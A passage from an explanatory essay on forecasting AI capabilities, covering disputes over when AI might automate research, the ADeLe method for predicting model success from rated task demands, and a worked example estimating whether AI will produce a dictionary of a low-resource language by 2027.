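Patel's forecast depends on whether AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is already good at. Patel argues that it does, because laboratories care mainly about whether a new method works, and a persistent system that connects ideas from nearby fields can find many such methods. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier. If so, it was missing for those two years because nobody had combined the ideas behind it.

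The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has gone a long way without that ability. Another possible reply is that Ord's observation has the same ambiguity as Patel's question in 2023. The lack of evidence counts against the ability only to the extent that people have seriously tried to get AI to ask such questions and had a fair way to judge the results.

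Patel's forecast of 2030 is far more confident than Davidson's 8% chance by 2036, but Davidson deliberately excluded the kind of evidence that changed Patel's mind. A low prior can lead to a high forecast when the later evidence is strong. They would have to argue about whether success in mathematics is strong enough evidence about every other field.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

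When nobody has tried a task, the records of similar tasks can help forecasters, but it is hard to say what makes two tasks similar. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes ADeLe, a method that rates tasks and models on the same scales so that a forecaster can compare them directly.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven measure cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five measure knowledge of different subjects. Another measures how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. The last measures volume, meaning how much work the question involves. Ten easy additions are harder to get entirely right than one, though the arithmetic is no more advanced. The long Tower of Hanoi puzzles that early reasoning models failed were hard partly because they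 required so many moves.

A language model uses written descriptions and examples to rate each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The study tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate against the demand, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning would be expected to fail about half the questions at level 4.

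In their simplest example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. For real predictions, they train a classifier on the ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess.

The classifier's score is how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions did equally well on familiar tasks and worse on new ones. The chances predicted from the demand ratings were also fairly accurate, with an average error of about four percentage points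 even on new benchmarks.

The last of the three scores is the one that applies to an untried task, and it is much better than guessing but far from reliable. Zhou and colleagues think it fell because their 63 tasks left many combinations of demands uncovered and included too few extremely hard questions. The strongest models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so the classifier had few of their failures to train on, and predictions for reasoning models worsened most. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Current models would presumably fail even less often, so ADeLe would need harder questions before it could predict much about the difficult tasks that forecasters now argue about.

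ADeLe can still prevent the common mistake of treating all reasoning tasks as equally demanding. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), studies that reached different conclusions about whether AI can reason often used tests that demanded very different levels of reasoning. A forecaster who compares an untried task with "reasoning tasks" in general will make the same mistake.

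An ability profile also depends on how testers ran the model. For coding tasks, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, estimate the contributions of the model and the scaffold separately. They can then predict how a new combination of the two will do on a task for which they have no results. Their findings suggest that the working environment and the grading substantially affect measured performance. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies ability profiles to jobs, with experts judging how much each ability matters. Its scores rank how well a model fits a task but do not show whether the model is good enough to do it, so a suitability of 70% does not mean a 70% chance of success.

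### Discounting for one untried task

Suppose a linguist wonders whether AI will compile a dictionary of a language with few speakers from 200 hours of recordings by the end of 2027. She finds no record of anyone trying. The figures below are invented, but she could find or estimate real ones.

1. She fixes the terms. The dictionary must have 3,000 entries, a panel of fluent speakers must accept 95% of them, and the attempt may cost up to $5,000.

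2. She looks for tasks with similar demands that people have seriously tried with current models. ADeLe's scales help her choose, and she finds 20, of which models managed 12. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 13/22, or 59%. She lowers this to 50%, because people tend to try what they expect to work and because her recordings are unusual.

3. She allows for attempts she hasn't heard of. There may be a 10% chance that somebody tried, and a 50% chance that she would know of a success if a capable model had been used. The empty record lowers her estimate from 50% to 49%. The decades in which nobody tried don't enter the calculation anywhere else.

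4. She adds future models. If current ones can't do it, she gives a 40% chance that one released by the middle of 2027 will be able to. That brings p to 49% plus 40% of the remaining 51%, or 69%.

5. She asks who would try. Two university groups have the recordings and some interest, but neither has funding, so she sets a at 30%.

6. She estimates d. Even with a capable model, there is a 20% chance that the group uses it badly and fails. If it succeeds, there is a 25% chance that the speakers won't finish checking the entries in time. That makes d 80% × 75%, or 60%.

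Her forecast is 69% × 30% × 60%, or about 12%. If she pays for an attempt herself, it rises to 41%. If a colleague asks only whether a model will be able to do the job, she should say 69%.

The least certain of these figures is probably the chance that anyone tries. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the forecast could be from 4% to 25%. Raising p from 69% to 85% would increase the forecast only from 12% to 15%. She would therefore learn more about the likely outcome by emailing the two groups than by reading about benchmarks for another week.

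If 2027 ends with no dictionary and no news of an attempt, she should lower her estimate that a model could have produced the dictionary only from 69% to 65%. But if a group tried and the speakers rejected its dictionary, she should lower it to 31%.
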